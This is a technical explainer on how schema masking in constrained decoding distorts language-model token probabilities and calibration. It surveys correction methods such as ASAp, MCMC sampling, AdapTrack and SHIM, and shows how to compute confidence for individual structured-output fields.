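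Lost mass can also mean that the schema lacks an option. Suppose 0.40 of the lost 0.50 was on `null`, the JSON value for "nothing to report", because the ticket was too vague to judge. If the company permits `null` and defines it as "unclear", then `true`, `false` and `null` have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.40 before rescaling, and 0.50, 0.06 and 0.44 after it. The probability of `true` falls from 0.90 to 0.50, although the model and the ticket are the same.

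A constraint that rules out correct answers can make a model perform worse. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that forces models to write correctly typed TypeScript. The tool does not support some valid TypeScript features, such as calling a function before its definition, so it also blocks some correct programs. Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, solved 82.3% of the problems in one benchmark without the tool and 72.3% with it. When the tool blocked the continuation the model rated most probable, the model had to follow a very improbable one and often kept generating until it reached the time or length limit. In a separate experiment with syntax rules alone, a constraint that accepted every valid program raised the number of correct solutions by between 2.5% and 54%, depending on the model, while constraints that rejected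 some valid programs cut it by up to 97%.

A developer can therefore record the retained mass for each ticket and check which forbidden tokens account for the rest. If they are mostly variants of `true` and `false`, a clearer prompt should help. If they are mostly ways of declining to answer, the schema probably needs another option.

### From one step to a whole output

Masking also changes the relative probabilities of complete outputs. The natural standard of comparison is the schema-conditional distribution. This is the model's unmasked distribution over complete outputs, restricted to those that fit the schema and rescaled to sum to one. If the unmasked model is three times as likely to write one valid record as another, the ratio here is also three to one.

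To sample from it token by token, we need the probability of each next token t given that the finished output will be valid. Bayes' rule gives

```
p(t | text so far, output valid)
      p(t | text so far) × p(output valid | text so far, t)
  =   -----------------------------------------------------
                 p(output valid | text so far)
```

The denominator is the same for every t, so the correct weight for a token is the model's probability for it times the chance that the unconstrained model would then finish a valid output. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) call this second factor future validity in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. Masking checks only whether a valid ending exists. In effect, it sets the factor to 1 for every permitted token, even if the model would almost certainly break the schema after it.

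*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how much this can matter. A grammar accepts five-bit strings that either start with 1 or are all zeros. There are 17 valid strings, the 16 that start with 1 and 00000. The model is equally likely to pick 0 or 1 at each position, so each five-bit string has probability 1/32. Under the schema-conditional distribution, each valid string has probability 1/17.

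Under masking, both first bits are permitted, so the sampler picks 0 half the time. From there only zeros are legal and the mask forces the remaining four, so 00000 comes up with probability 1/2. The correct weights for the first bit are:

| First bit | Model's probability | Future validity | Product | Correct probability | Under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
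| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

The error is closely related to the lost mass. At every step the mask divides the chosen token's probability by the retained mass, so over a whole output

```
masked probability = model's probability / product of the retained masses
```

For 00000, the mask discards half the probability at each of the last four steps. The product of the fractions it keeps is 1/16, so the masked probability is 1/32 divided by 1/16, or 1/2. For 10110, the mask discards nothing and the probability stays at 1/32. Masking therefore favours the outputs that needed the most correction. The product is also useful for diagnosis because its average over many masked runs equals the model's chance of producing valid output without a mask. Here the average is ½ × 1/16 + ½ × 1 = 17/32.

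*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a realistic case in code completion. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. The model assigns a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. The mask permits the token "matrix" because some valid names start with it. Two tokens later it forbids "rank", which has 99.59% of the probability at that point, and little remains except "power". Masked generation therefore produces `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time.

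The same thing can happen with a list of options in a schema. Suppose the company's categories include "outage" and "security review" but not "security breach", and that for some ticket the model gives "security breach" 0.60, "outage" 0.35 and "security review" 0.05. The mask allows "security" and then forces "review", so "security review" gets 0.65, although its schema-conditional probability is 0.05/0.40, or about 0.13. This wouldn't happen if no option began with "security", because the mask would then reject "security breach" at its first token.

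### When the distortion is small

Nie and colleagues prove that masking gives the correct next-token probabilities exactly when all the permitted tokens have the same future validity. A single choice among one-token options usually comes close to meeting this condition. After `true` or `false` in the last field of the ticket record, only a closing brace remains, and the model is about equally likely to write it in either case. For a given explanation, 0.90 and 0.10 are then the right schema-conditional probabilities, however much probability the mask removed at that step.

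The distortion is also small if the model nearly always follows the schema without a mask. Masking and the schema-conditional distribution both give every valid output at least its original probability. They can differ only in how they distribute the rest, which is the model's original probability of writing something invalid. So the probability of any event under masking differs from its schema-conditional value by at most that amount. In the five-bit example, the limit is 15/32, or 0.47, and the actual gap for 00000 is 0.44. OpenAI's specially trained model matched complicated schemas 93% of the time before the company added a mask, so the average gap on such schemas is at most 0.07.

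The gap can be much larger for models that do not follow the format well. Nie and colleagues measured it for Qwen3-8B on small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, few enough to compute both distributions exactly. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. The model had about one chance in ten million of writing a string of 16 balanced brackets unaided, and on those strings the distance was 0.996, so the two distributions barely overlapped.

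Nie and colleagues also show that speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, doesn't correct the errors that masking introduces. In this method, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them. The check exactly preserves the distribution it uses, so if the server checks against masked probabilities, the output follows the masked distribution, including all its errors.

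### Sampling from the schema-conditional distribution

The simplest correction is rejection sampling. The developer turns the mask off, checks each finished output against the schema, and discards the invalid ones. The remaining outputs follow the schema-conditional distribution exactly, and the method works with any service that returns text. The average number of attempts per valid output is 1 divided by the chance that an output is valid, so a model whose outputs are valid 93% of the time needs 1.08. But *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B generated test scripts for the SQLite database in a strict format, only 2 of 500 outputs were valid, or about 250 attempts for each usable script. Longer outputs are more likely to fail. If each token has a 1% chance of breaking the format, an output of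 200 tokens is valid only 13% of the time.

**ASAp**, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024 for "grammar-aligned decoding", starts by setting every permitted token's future validity to 1. Whenever it finds an invalid prefix, it subtracts that prefix's probability from the tokens that led there, and later samples use the corrected weights. In the five-bit example, the dead ends are 01, 001, 0001 and 00001. As ASAp finds them in that order, the probability of starting with 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17.

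ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, compare it to sampling without replacement, since the sampler never repeats an error. They tested it on three-letter strings over A, B and C, all equally likely. In one test they forbade every string starting with A except AAC. Masking then produced AAC a third of the time, when the correct rate was one in 19. They measured the error with the KL divergence, an average log ratio between the probabilities of two distributions, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. It was 0.38 for masking and 0.001 for ASAp, about the level of sampling noise. ASAp needed 1.23 model evaluations per token, against 1.11 for masking. When only two of the 27 strings were valid, ASAp needed 5.7.

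Melcer and colleagues' method, AprAD, keeps most of the text when it reaches an error, whereas ASAp starts again from the beginning. In the test with AAC, AprAD's divergence was 0.15, so it removed more than half of the distortion. When only two strings were valid, it needed 2.7 evaluations per token.

Real grammars have far more dead ends than these toy languages. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging, and that its estimates can get worse along the way. After 100 samples of SQLite scripts, ASAp was further from the correct distribution than plain masking was.

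**MCMC sampling**, their alternative, starts with a masked output and repeatedly tries to replace it. In each round it cuts the current output at some point, regenerates the rest under the mask, and then decides whether to accept the new version. If P is the model's unmasked probability for an output, and q(b | a) is the probability of proposing output b when the current output is a, the chance of acceptance is

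```
min( 1,  P(new) × q(current | new) / ( P(current) × q(new | current) ) )
```

This rule makes the outputs converge to the schema-conditional distribution. The total probability of all valid outputs, which nobody can compute for a large grammar, appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

In the simplest variant, Restart, each proposal is a new masked output. The fraction reduces to the new output's product of retained masses divided by the current one's. In the five-bit example, a proposed move from 00000 to a string starting with 1 is always accepted, and a proposed move in the other direction is accepted one time in 16. The probability that the current output is 00000 falls from 0.5 to 0.27 after one round, 0.16 after two, and 0.059 after ten, which equals 1/17 to three decimal places.

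On 15 bit-vector problems (short formulas about binary numbers), ten rounds of Restart reduced the KL divergence about fivefold compared with masking and almost ninefold compared with ten rounds of ASAp. Each output required about ten further generations. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether the better samples were useful as starting inputs for a program that searches for bugs in SQLite. The program reached 33.7% of SQLite's code branches with samples from the best MCMC variant, compared with 28.3% with masked samples. The variants that came closest to the correct distribution reached slightly fewer branches than the other variants.

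**AdapTrack** goes back and changes earlier tokens during generation. Like ASAp, it keeps an estimate of future validity for every prefix it has visited, starting at 1. When the mask rules out tokens, the estimates for earlier prefixes fall, which changes the probabilities of the earlier choices. AdapTrack then keeps each earlier choice with a probability equal to that choice's new probability divided by its old one, and otherwise picks a different token.

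In the PyTorch example, the model first chose "matrix" with probability 60.46%. Once the mask rules out "rank", the corrected probability of "matrix" is 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps the token with probability 0.55/60.46, or 0.91%. In the other 99% of cases, it goes back to the start of the name, where the most likely continuation is `linalg.matrix_rank`.

Li and colleagues built a test set around functions that have moved to longer names in newer versions of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. AdapTrack's largest relative gains in accuracy over masking were 361% on this test set, 39% on real GitHub code that uses the same functions, and 8% on HumanEval, a general programming benchmark. The first test set selects for the problem that AdapTrack solves, so HumanEval is a better guide to what most users would gain.

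### SHIM and learning the correction in advance

All of these methods do extra work for every output. Companies usually fill in the same schema many thousands of times, so it makes sense to estimate future validity once and reuse the estimate. An exact calculation is impractical for most grammars. Nie and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, even for a simple model that ignores preceding text. It is feasible for small closed languages, and it removed the distortion completely on JSON languages of up to 2,000 strings. An estimate that looks only one token ahead takes less computation, but it reduced the gap for brackets by only 14% and increased it for some of the JSON languages.

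SHIM, the method Özgü and colleagues propose, trains a small model to predict future validity from information the grammar engine already has. The engine's parser tracks the position in the overall structure, and its lexer tracks progress through an unfinished word. In one test grammar, an output that has reached `(bv` could continue as `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`. The parser is still at the opening bracket, but the lexer has already narrowed the possibilities to three. SHIM uses both states and the candidate next token.

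Özgü and colleagues train it by drawing 1,000 outputs from the language model without a mask and running each through the parser. Every token becomes one training example, labelled 1 if the finished output was valid and 0 if not. They fit either a logistic regression or a small neural network with two hidden layers, which takes at most five minutes. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of the predicted validity to the logit of each permitted token. This multiplies the token's probability by the prediction, as the formula requires, and the mask still guarantees a valid result.

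They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 14 bit-vector grammars and compared it with ASAp and a masking tool called SynCode. The KL divergences here are averages over the 14 grammars. For comparison, masking in the five-bit example has a KL divergence of 0.47.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Grammars on which it beat masking | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (SynCode) | 0.165 | – | 2.97 |
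| ASAp | 0.351 | 3 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 11 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 12 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 7 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression removed more than three quarters of the distortion and was faster than masking alone. Özgü and colleagues suggest that its outputs are shorter because it avoids dead ends in which the mask forces long completions. ASAp did poorly partly because they stopped it after 100 samples per grammar to limit computation.

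There is less evidence about more complicated grammars. Özgü and colleagues tried four database queries in SQL. The logistic regression had a lower divergence than masking on three of them and a higher one on the fourth (0.375 against 0.251), which was the only query that combined several tables. SHIM took 4.8 seconds per query on average and masking took 3.9. ASAp took about 80 seconds, and with the full SQL grammar it took 84 minutes to produce a single sample.

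SHIM can also miss differences in future validity when records contain free text. Its inputs describe the position in the grammar, and two explanations of a ticket can leave the parser and lexer in the same state. If the model tends to write "unclear" after one explanation and `true` after the other, their future validities differ, but SHIM can distinguish them only through the next token. Bit-vector formulas contain no free text, so the tests on them don't measure how serious this problem is.

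### Training for reward

In GrammarRL, Tuccio and colleagues train the model to produce good outputs under the mask rather than to recover the original distribution. The method needs no labelled answers. For each input, the model generates several valid outputs, and a frozen copy of the original model gives each one two scores. One is the average log probability of the output's tokens given the input, without the mask. The other is the average log probability of the input's tokens given the output, which penalises generic answers that would fit any input. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others for the same input, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

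On three tasks, including two that require JSON records, the trained models beat the untrained ones by 9.8 points on average when both always took the most probable permitted token. That improvement may be all a developer needs if the software uses only the answer. But the training shifts probability towards outputs with high scores, so the token probabilities no longer represent the original model's distribution. Neither score rewards the model for giving a probability of 0.8 to answers that are right 80% of the time.

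### Which probabilities the software reports

A user who reads logprobs needs to know whether the software computed them before or after applying the mask. In the ticket example, the logprob of `true` is −0.80 before the mask (a probability of 0.45) and −0.11 after it (0.90).

The documentation for vLLM, an open-source server, describes two settings for reporting probabilities. The default, "raw_logprobs", uses the logits as they reach the sampler, before temperature and any repetition penalties. The alternative, "processed_logprobs", uses them after these adjustments. Despite its name, the default should include the effect of the grammar mask. vLLM applies the mask in a separate function, and *vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive*, an independent guide to the code, places that step between the model's computation and the sampler. AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for running models on its own chips,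 also masks the logits before sampling. Because the default excludes temperature, a vLLM server running at a temperature of 0.5 would report 0.90 for `true` but draw it about 99% of the time.

If a service returns the most probable alternatives at each position, users can check whether it calculates their probabilities before or after masking. If the probabilities of `true` and `false` add up to 1 at the "urgent" field on every ticket, and forbidden tokens are absent or have a logprob of minus infinity, the service calculates them after masking. If forbidden tokens appear with ordinary logprobs, it calculates them before masking.

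If a server reports probabilities computed after masking, the developer can recover the lost mass by sending a second request without a schema. The prompt contains the ticket and the partial record up to `"urgent":`, and the developer requests one token with its logprobs. In the example, the probabilities of `true` and `false` would add up to 0.50. vLLM can also return logprobs for a given list of tokens, so the developer can get those of `true` and `false` even if they are not among the most probable tokens.

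Hosted services offer less, and some of OpenAI's newer models return no logprobs with a schema, as the developer forum reports showed. Users can still count answers over repeated runs, but if the service enforces the schema with a mask, the counts reflect the masked distribution and can't show how much probability the mask removed, however many runs there are.

### What the corrections restore

Rejection sampling, ASAp, MCMC, AdapTrack and SHIM all target the schema-conditional distribution, which is the model's probability of writing each output given that the output fits the schema. That probability can differ from the probability that the answer is right.

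Suppose that on half of its runs for some ticket, the model writes a clear explanation and then gives `true` a probability of 0.90 and `false` 0.10, so the mask removes nothing. On the other half, it writes a doubtful explanation and then gives 0.90 to a forbidden "unclear" and 0.05 to each of the two permitted values. Masking returns `true` in 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 70% of runs. A perfect correction gives the doubtful explanations a tenth of the weight of the clear ones, because they lead to valid output a tenth as often. This raises the share of `true` to (0.90 + 0.05) / 1.10, or 86%. The correction restores the model's own distribution over valid records, but it also removes most of the runs with doubtful explanations.

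The distorted number is the better forecast if experienced agents judge 70% of such tickets urgent, and the corrected number is better if they judge 86% urgent. We can't tell from the schema which forecast is better, because that depends on whether the model's probabilities were calibrated before masking.

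## From token probabilities to the probability of a field

The verdict `true` is usually a single token, so its probability is easy to find. A category such as "security review" takes several tokens, an account number takes more, and the "reason" field may take fifty. To get one number for a field, a developer has to pick out its tokens and combine their probabilities. The goal is the field probability, which is the probability that the field takes a given value, summed over all the ways the model could reach that value.

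### Finding a field's tokens

An interface that returns logprobs lists each token with its text and logprob. The developer joins the texts, notes where each token starts and ends, parses the record to locate the value, and keeps the tokens that overlap it. Searching the output for the word `true` can match the wrong tokens, because the explanation may contain that word too.

The calculation also has to include the token that ends the value, even if that token contains other punctuation. Suppose the options include "outage" and "outage (planned)". The tokens of "outage" alone give the probability that the value starts with that word, which is true of both options. The closing quotation mark after "outage" is what rules out the longer option. In the same way, `1` may be the start of `12` until a comma or a brace follows.

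*VERDICT* (2026), a system that locates extracted values on a scanned page, generates all the fields of a record in one output. For each field, it then computes the mean, minimum, spread and number of the logprobs from that field's tokens alone. In *Native Association* (Dmitriev and Liba, 2026), a small vision-language model reads players' shirt numbers from sports broadcasts under a grammar mask. Dmitriev and Liba run the finished output through the model once more without the mask to get the probabilities before masking, which adds about 10% to the generation time.

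### Product, mean and minimum

Suppose the model fills in a "category" field with the probabilities below. The table omits the closing quotation mark, whose probability here is about 1.

| Value | Token probabilities | Product | Length-normalised mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| security review | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| outage | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| security breach | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

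Of the three, only the product is a probability. It is the chain rule applied to the value, and the products sum to 1. The length-normalised mean of k tokens is the geometric mean of their probabilities, which is the k-th root of the product. These means sum to 1.48, so they can't be the probabilities of competing options. They also rank "security breach" above "outage", which the model is slightly more likely to write. Counting the closing quotation mark as a third token would raise the mean for "security review" from 0.65 to 0.75 without changing the model's behaviour.

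Developers normalise for length because the product of the token probabilities tends to be lower for longer values. But a mean can hide a single uncertain token. If nine digits of an account number have a probability of 0.999 and the tenth has 0.55, the geometric mean is 0.94, whereas the product and the minimum are both about 0.55. The minimum is never lower than the product, and a reviewer can use it to find the digit to check.

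The choice of rule hardly matters for short fields. Dmitriev and Liba found no material difference between the rules on shirt numbers of one or two tokens. When they kept only the half of the numbers with the highest confidence scores, precision rose from 0.71 to 0.96. Developers can avoid the choice by giving the options one-token labels such as A, B, C and D, as *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) does, because the product, mean and minimum of a single probability are the same.

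Business documents are harder. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to extract fields from invoices and tested several confidence scores on 267 fields, 73% of which were correct. The average logprob of the value's tokens had an AUROC of 0.705 and an ECE of 0.245. Its Brier score was 0.253, worse than the 0.196 from always forecasting 73%. Kumar's explanation is that many errors came from the document. If a scan is blurred, the model may confidently copy a misread digit. But the logprobs contained more information than their average. A classifier trained on 14 summary statistics from two extraction calls, including the minimum and the spread, reached an AUROC of 0.880.

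### Averages over a whole record

Brackets and key names cause a larger distortion. Once the model has started a record, the schema nearly fixes them, so their probabilities are close to 1 whether or not the model is sure of the values. According to Dmitriev and Liba, a JSON key takes three to five tokens. If a record has ten fields of five tokens each, and one value token has probability 0.5 while every other token is near 1, the geometric mean over the 50 tokens is 0.986 and the arithmetic mean is 0.99. Adding more fields would raise both means without making the model any surer of that value.

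A record is also wrong if any one of its fields is wrong. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, tested this on records of personal data with 56 possible categories. GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the records. The average logprob over the record was an inconsistent guide to which records contained errors, and its usefulness varied widely between models. (Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which developed the competing method in their tests.)

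Their own method scores each field by asking another model to check the record, and one of its steps combines these scores with a harmonic mean, which low scores dominate. With nine fields at 0.99 and one at 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.90 and the harmonic mean is 0.52. Neither mean is the probability that the whole record is right, which would be the product of the scores, 0.09, if the scores were calibrated and errors in the fields were independent.

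### Several spellings of one value

The probability of a field's value should include every way of writing that value. Suppose a free-text field asks for the customer's device, and the model gives "laptop" 0.35, "PC" 0.30 and "computer" 0.25. If the company treats "PC" and "computer" as the same thing, that value has a probability of 0.55, even though "laptop" is the most probable string. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. It also affects numbers and dates, since `2` and `2.0` are equal and people write dates in many ways. A fixed date format or a list of options reduces the number of ways to write a value, but the mask then redistributes probability according to how strings begin, regardless of their meaning.

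Sometimes a developer can show that unlisted spellings can't change which option ranks first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) compares the probability outside the list with the gap between the top two options. Suppose "outage" has 0.50, "billing" 0.15, other listed options 0.10, and unlisted strings 0.25. Even if every unlisted string meant "billing", that option would reach only 0.40. So "outage" ranks first either way, but its field probability could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75.

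Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to divide each option's probability by the probability the model gives its wording when shown the kind of task but not the particular question. This compensates for rare wordings, but the resulting scores can only rank the options and are no longer probabilities.

### When many answers are good

In a free-text field, a low probability for the top answer may only mean that there are many good answers, such as different ways to explain why a ticket is urgent.

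Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, tried to allow for this by looking at many outputs at once. They fine-tuned two small, older models, BART and Flan-T5, on translation, question answering and summarisation. For each input they used beam search, which keeps the most promising partial outputs at every step, to find 100 high-probability sequences. They then computed two scores:

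```
ratio          = p(most probable sequence) / p(k-th most probable sequence)
tail thinness  = sum over the 100 sequences of (rescaled probability)²
```

They chose k separately for each task and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1 for the second score. Tail thinness is 1 if one sequence has all the probability, 0.25 if four sequences share it equally, and 0.01 if all 100 do. A model with a few good answers therefore still scores far higher than one with no preference.

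Flores and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each score and the quality of the output. For BART on German–English translation, both new scores had a correlation of about 0.65, compared with 0.03 for the average token probability and 0.51 for the best earlier method. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the new scores had a correlation of about 0.10, compared with 0.30 for the best earlier method. The new scores did best on six of nine data sets for BART and four of nine for Flan-T5.

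Despite the title, these results concern ranking, so they can't show that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The scores also don't account for meaning. Four paraphrases of one explanation and four different dates for the same delivery both give a tail thinness of 0.25, but only the dates are a reason for doubt. In a category field with one right answer, probability spread over several options does indicate uncertainty about which one to write.

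### Field order

In the ticket schema, "reason" comes before "urgent". Suppose that for some ticket, 60% of the reasons the model might write lead to `true` with a probability of 0.98. The other 40% point out that the problem can wait, and after them `true` has a probability of only 0.05. The field probability is

```
p(true) = 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.608
```

No single run shows this number, because the logprob next to the verdict depends on which kind of reason the sampler drew. The probability of `true` is 0.98 after one kind and 0.05 after the other. The verdict's probability is 0.98 in 97% of the runs that end in `true`, and 0.95 in 97% of the runs that end in `false`. So the company would see a very confident answer almost every time, even though a second run would often reverse it.

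*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes the general rule as a sum over every possible piece of reasoning:

```
p(answer | ticket) = sum over reasons r of
                     p(r | ticket) × p(answer | ticket, r)
```

Multiplying the two probabilities from one run gives the probability of one exact explanation together with one answer, not this sum. For a 50-token explanation, the product is close to zero. *PiCSAR* (2025) uses the logarithm of this product to choose among several chains of reasoning.

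The probability of every field after the first also depends on the fields before it. If "category" precedes "urgent", the visible probability of `true` is conditional on the category the model wrote. If the model reasons in a hidden scratchpad before it produces the record, even the first field is conditional on that reasoning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) warns for this reason that the probability of an answer letter at the first step does not measure the probability of the answer the model gives after reasoning.

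The company could put "urgent" first and read the probability directly. But this would be the probability of `true` when the model answers without an explanation, which need not be 0.608. The answer might also be worse, because the model could no longer work through the ticket before deciding. Schemas for reasoning tasks often put the explanation first. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, a "thought" field precedes "answer" even when the answer is only a letter from A to D.

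### Estimating the field probability by repeated sampling

Nobody can list every reason the model might write, but counting verdicts over n runs at temperature 1 averages over them. For fields with several spellings, the company should first convert the values to one standard form. For 50 runs of the example, the standard error of the share of `true` is

```
sqrt( p × (1 − p) / n ) = sqrt( 0.608 × 0.392 / 50 ) ≈ 0.07
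```

About 95% of such estimates lie between 0.47 and 0.74. Estimates this precise can rule out 0.98 and 0.05, but often can't distinguish the true value from 0.5. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. If all 50 runs return `true`, the formula gives an error of zero, which is too low. A model with a 6% chance of writing `false` would produce 50 straight `true` verdicts about one time in 22.

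If logprobs are available, the company can average the probability of `true` over the runs instead of counting verdicts. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses a similar average over sampled reasoning as a step towards choosing an answer. In the example, averaging the probabilities lowers the standard error only from 0.069 to 0.064, because nearly all the variation comes from which reason the model writes. It would help much more if the verdict were still uncertain after every reason.

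A confidence score based on a few samples is coarse. Kumar used agreement among five runs, which can take only six values. This score had an ECE of 0.075, far better than the average logprob's 0.245, but its AUROC of 0.744 was only slightly higher than the average logprob's. Whether the field probability also matches how often the verdict is right depends on the model's training.

### Confidence after reasoning

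The 0.98 in the ticket example largely measures whether the verdict agrees with the explanation. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tests how well such numbers separate right answers from wrong ones in vision-language models. It uses the prediction rejection ratio, which is based on how quickly the error rate falls as the least confident answers are removed. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

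Prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to reason first raised its accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, from 63.6% to 70.4%. But the ratio for the answer's token probability fell from 0.43 to 0.22, while the ratio for agreement among ten samples improved from 0.35 to 0.68. On photographs of pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the ratio for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

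Welch and colleagues then checked the cause using 3,900 general-knowledge questions about images, all ones where the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer. They replaced each mention with a blank marker and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The mentions had made the answer more predictable but no more likely to be right.

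The text before the answer may still contain useful information. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) compared scores from the answer's tokens with scores from the whole response, including the reasoning. They tested five open models on three sets of mathematical word problems and combined the token probabilities by arithmetic or geometric mean. The table gives the ECE of each score for two of the models.

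| Model and test set | Accuracy | Whole response, arithmetic | Whole response, geometric | Answer only, arithmetic | Answer only, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
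| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The whole-response scores were better calibrated in nearly every case, with small exceptions for the geometric mean on SVAMP. For Qwen3-8B, the ECE of the answer-only scores equals the model's error rate on all three sets, as it would for a constant forecast of 1, so the answer's tokens carried almost no usable information. Over the whole response, average token probabilities tended to rise when the final answer was right and fall when it was wrong. These differences were small at any one token but added up.

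However, the good calibration on the easier sets was partly luck. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.82 on GSM8K to 0.35 on the harder GSMHard, but the ECE figures suggest that its average token probability stayed at around 0.8. A solution's average token probability need not equal the chance that the solution is right, though the two happened to be close on GSM8K. Recalibration with labelled examples helped a great deal. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of Llama's answer-only arithmetic mean on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.064, although corrections fitted on one model or test set sometimes made calibration worse on another.

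### When the format changes the answer

A schema can also change which answer the model gives. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) give the example of solving 3(2x − 1) = 81 with a schema that has only an "answer" field. Under the mask, the model wrote 27, the value of the intermediate step 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

Their method, Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding, has the model write a draft with no constraints, then adds the draft to the prompt and generates the record under the mask. On GSM8K, this raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with one billion parameters, and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B was only two points.

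Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the loss in accuracy to the mask. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, their 14-billion-parameter model got 76.0% right with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the schema, and 47.6% when they added the mask. But if a schema has only an answer field, the mask stops the model from writing out its working, which could explain much of the drop.

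Other experiments suggest that the mask matters less. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format without enforcement. Letting the open models answer freely and reformat afterwards recovered most of their loss, which supports the remedy proposed by Reddy and colleagues but not their explanation of the cause.

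*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mask can't reduce accuracy if the reasoning is already fixed and the correct answer fits the schema, because masking never lowers the probability of a valid output. The proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. It also doesn't cover masking while the model is still reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues found that reasoning inside JSON can do worse than reasoning in free text. The effect also varies by model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing a grammar lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3.

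A developer therefore has to measure the model's accuracy with and without the schema. Letting the model reason first, in a draft or a "reason" field, usually improves accuracy, but it makes the answer's probability conditional on that reasoning. In the equation example, the wrong answer 27 had a probability of 0.46 without a draft, and 14 had a probability of nearly 1 with one. A mistaken draft could give a wrong answer an equally high probability.

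Reddy and colleagues also report that drafting raised the average response probability of Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K from 0.393 to 0.527, which they call higher confidence. But a higher average is not evidence of better calibration. The two figures are also probabilities of different events, since the first is the probability of a record and the second is the joint probability of a draft and a record.

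## Why pretraining can produce calibration and later training can remove it

Pretraining only raises the probability that a model assigns to human-written text, without any feedback on whether the model's answers are right. Base models are nevertheless often calibrated, while the chat models built from them often are not.

### What the pretraining loss rewards

The pretraining loss is the log score applied to text. For each token in a passage, it is minus the log of the probability the model gave that token. By the chain rule, these losses add up to minus the log probability of the whole passage.

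Suppose that on a large set of trivia questions, the model gives its favourite answer a total probability of 0.7, counting every way of wording it. According to the text it is learning from, that answer is right on only 60% of the questions. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the favourite by 6/7, and of everything else by 4/3, would lower the favourite's total to 0.6. The average loss per question would change by

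```
0.6 × ln(7/6) − 0.4 × ln(4/3) = 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023
```

The loss rises slightly where the favourite is right and falls by more where it is wrong. If the favourite already had a probability of 0.6, no such shift would lower the average loss, because the log score is proper. The number of wordings makes no difference, because their probabilities all change by the same factor.

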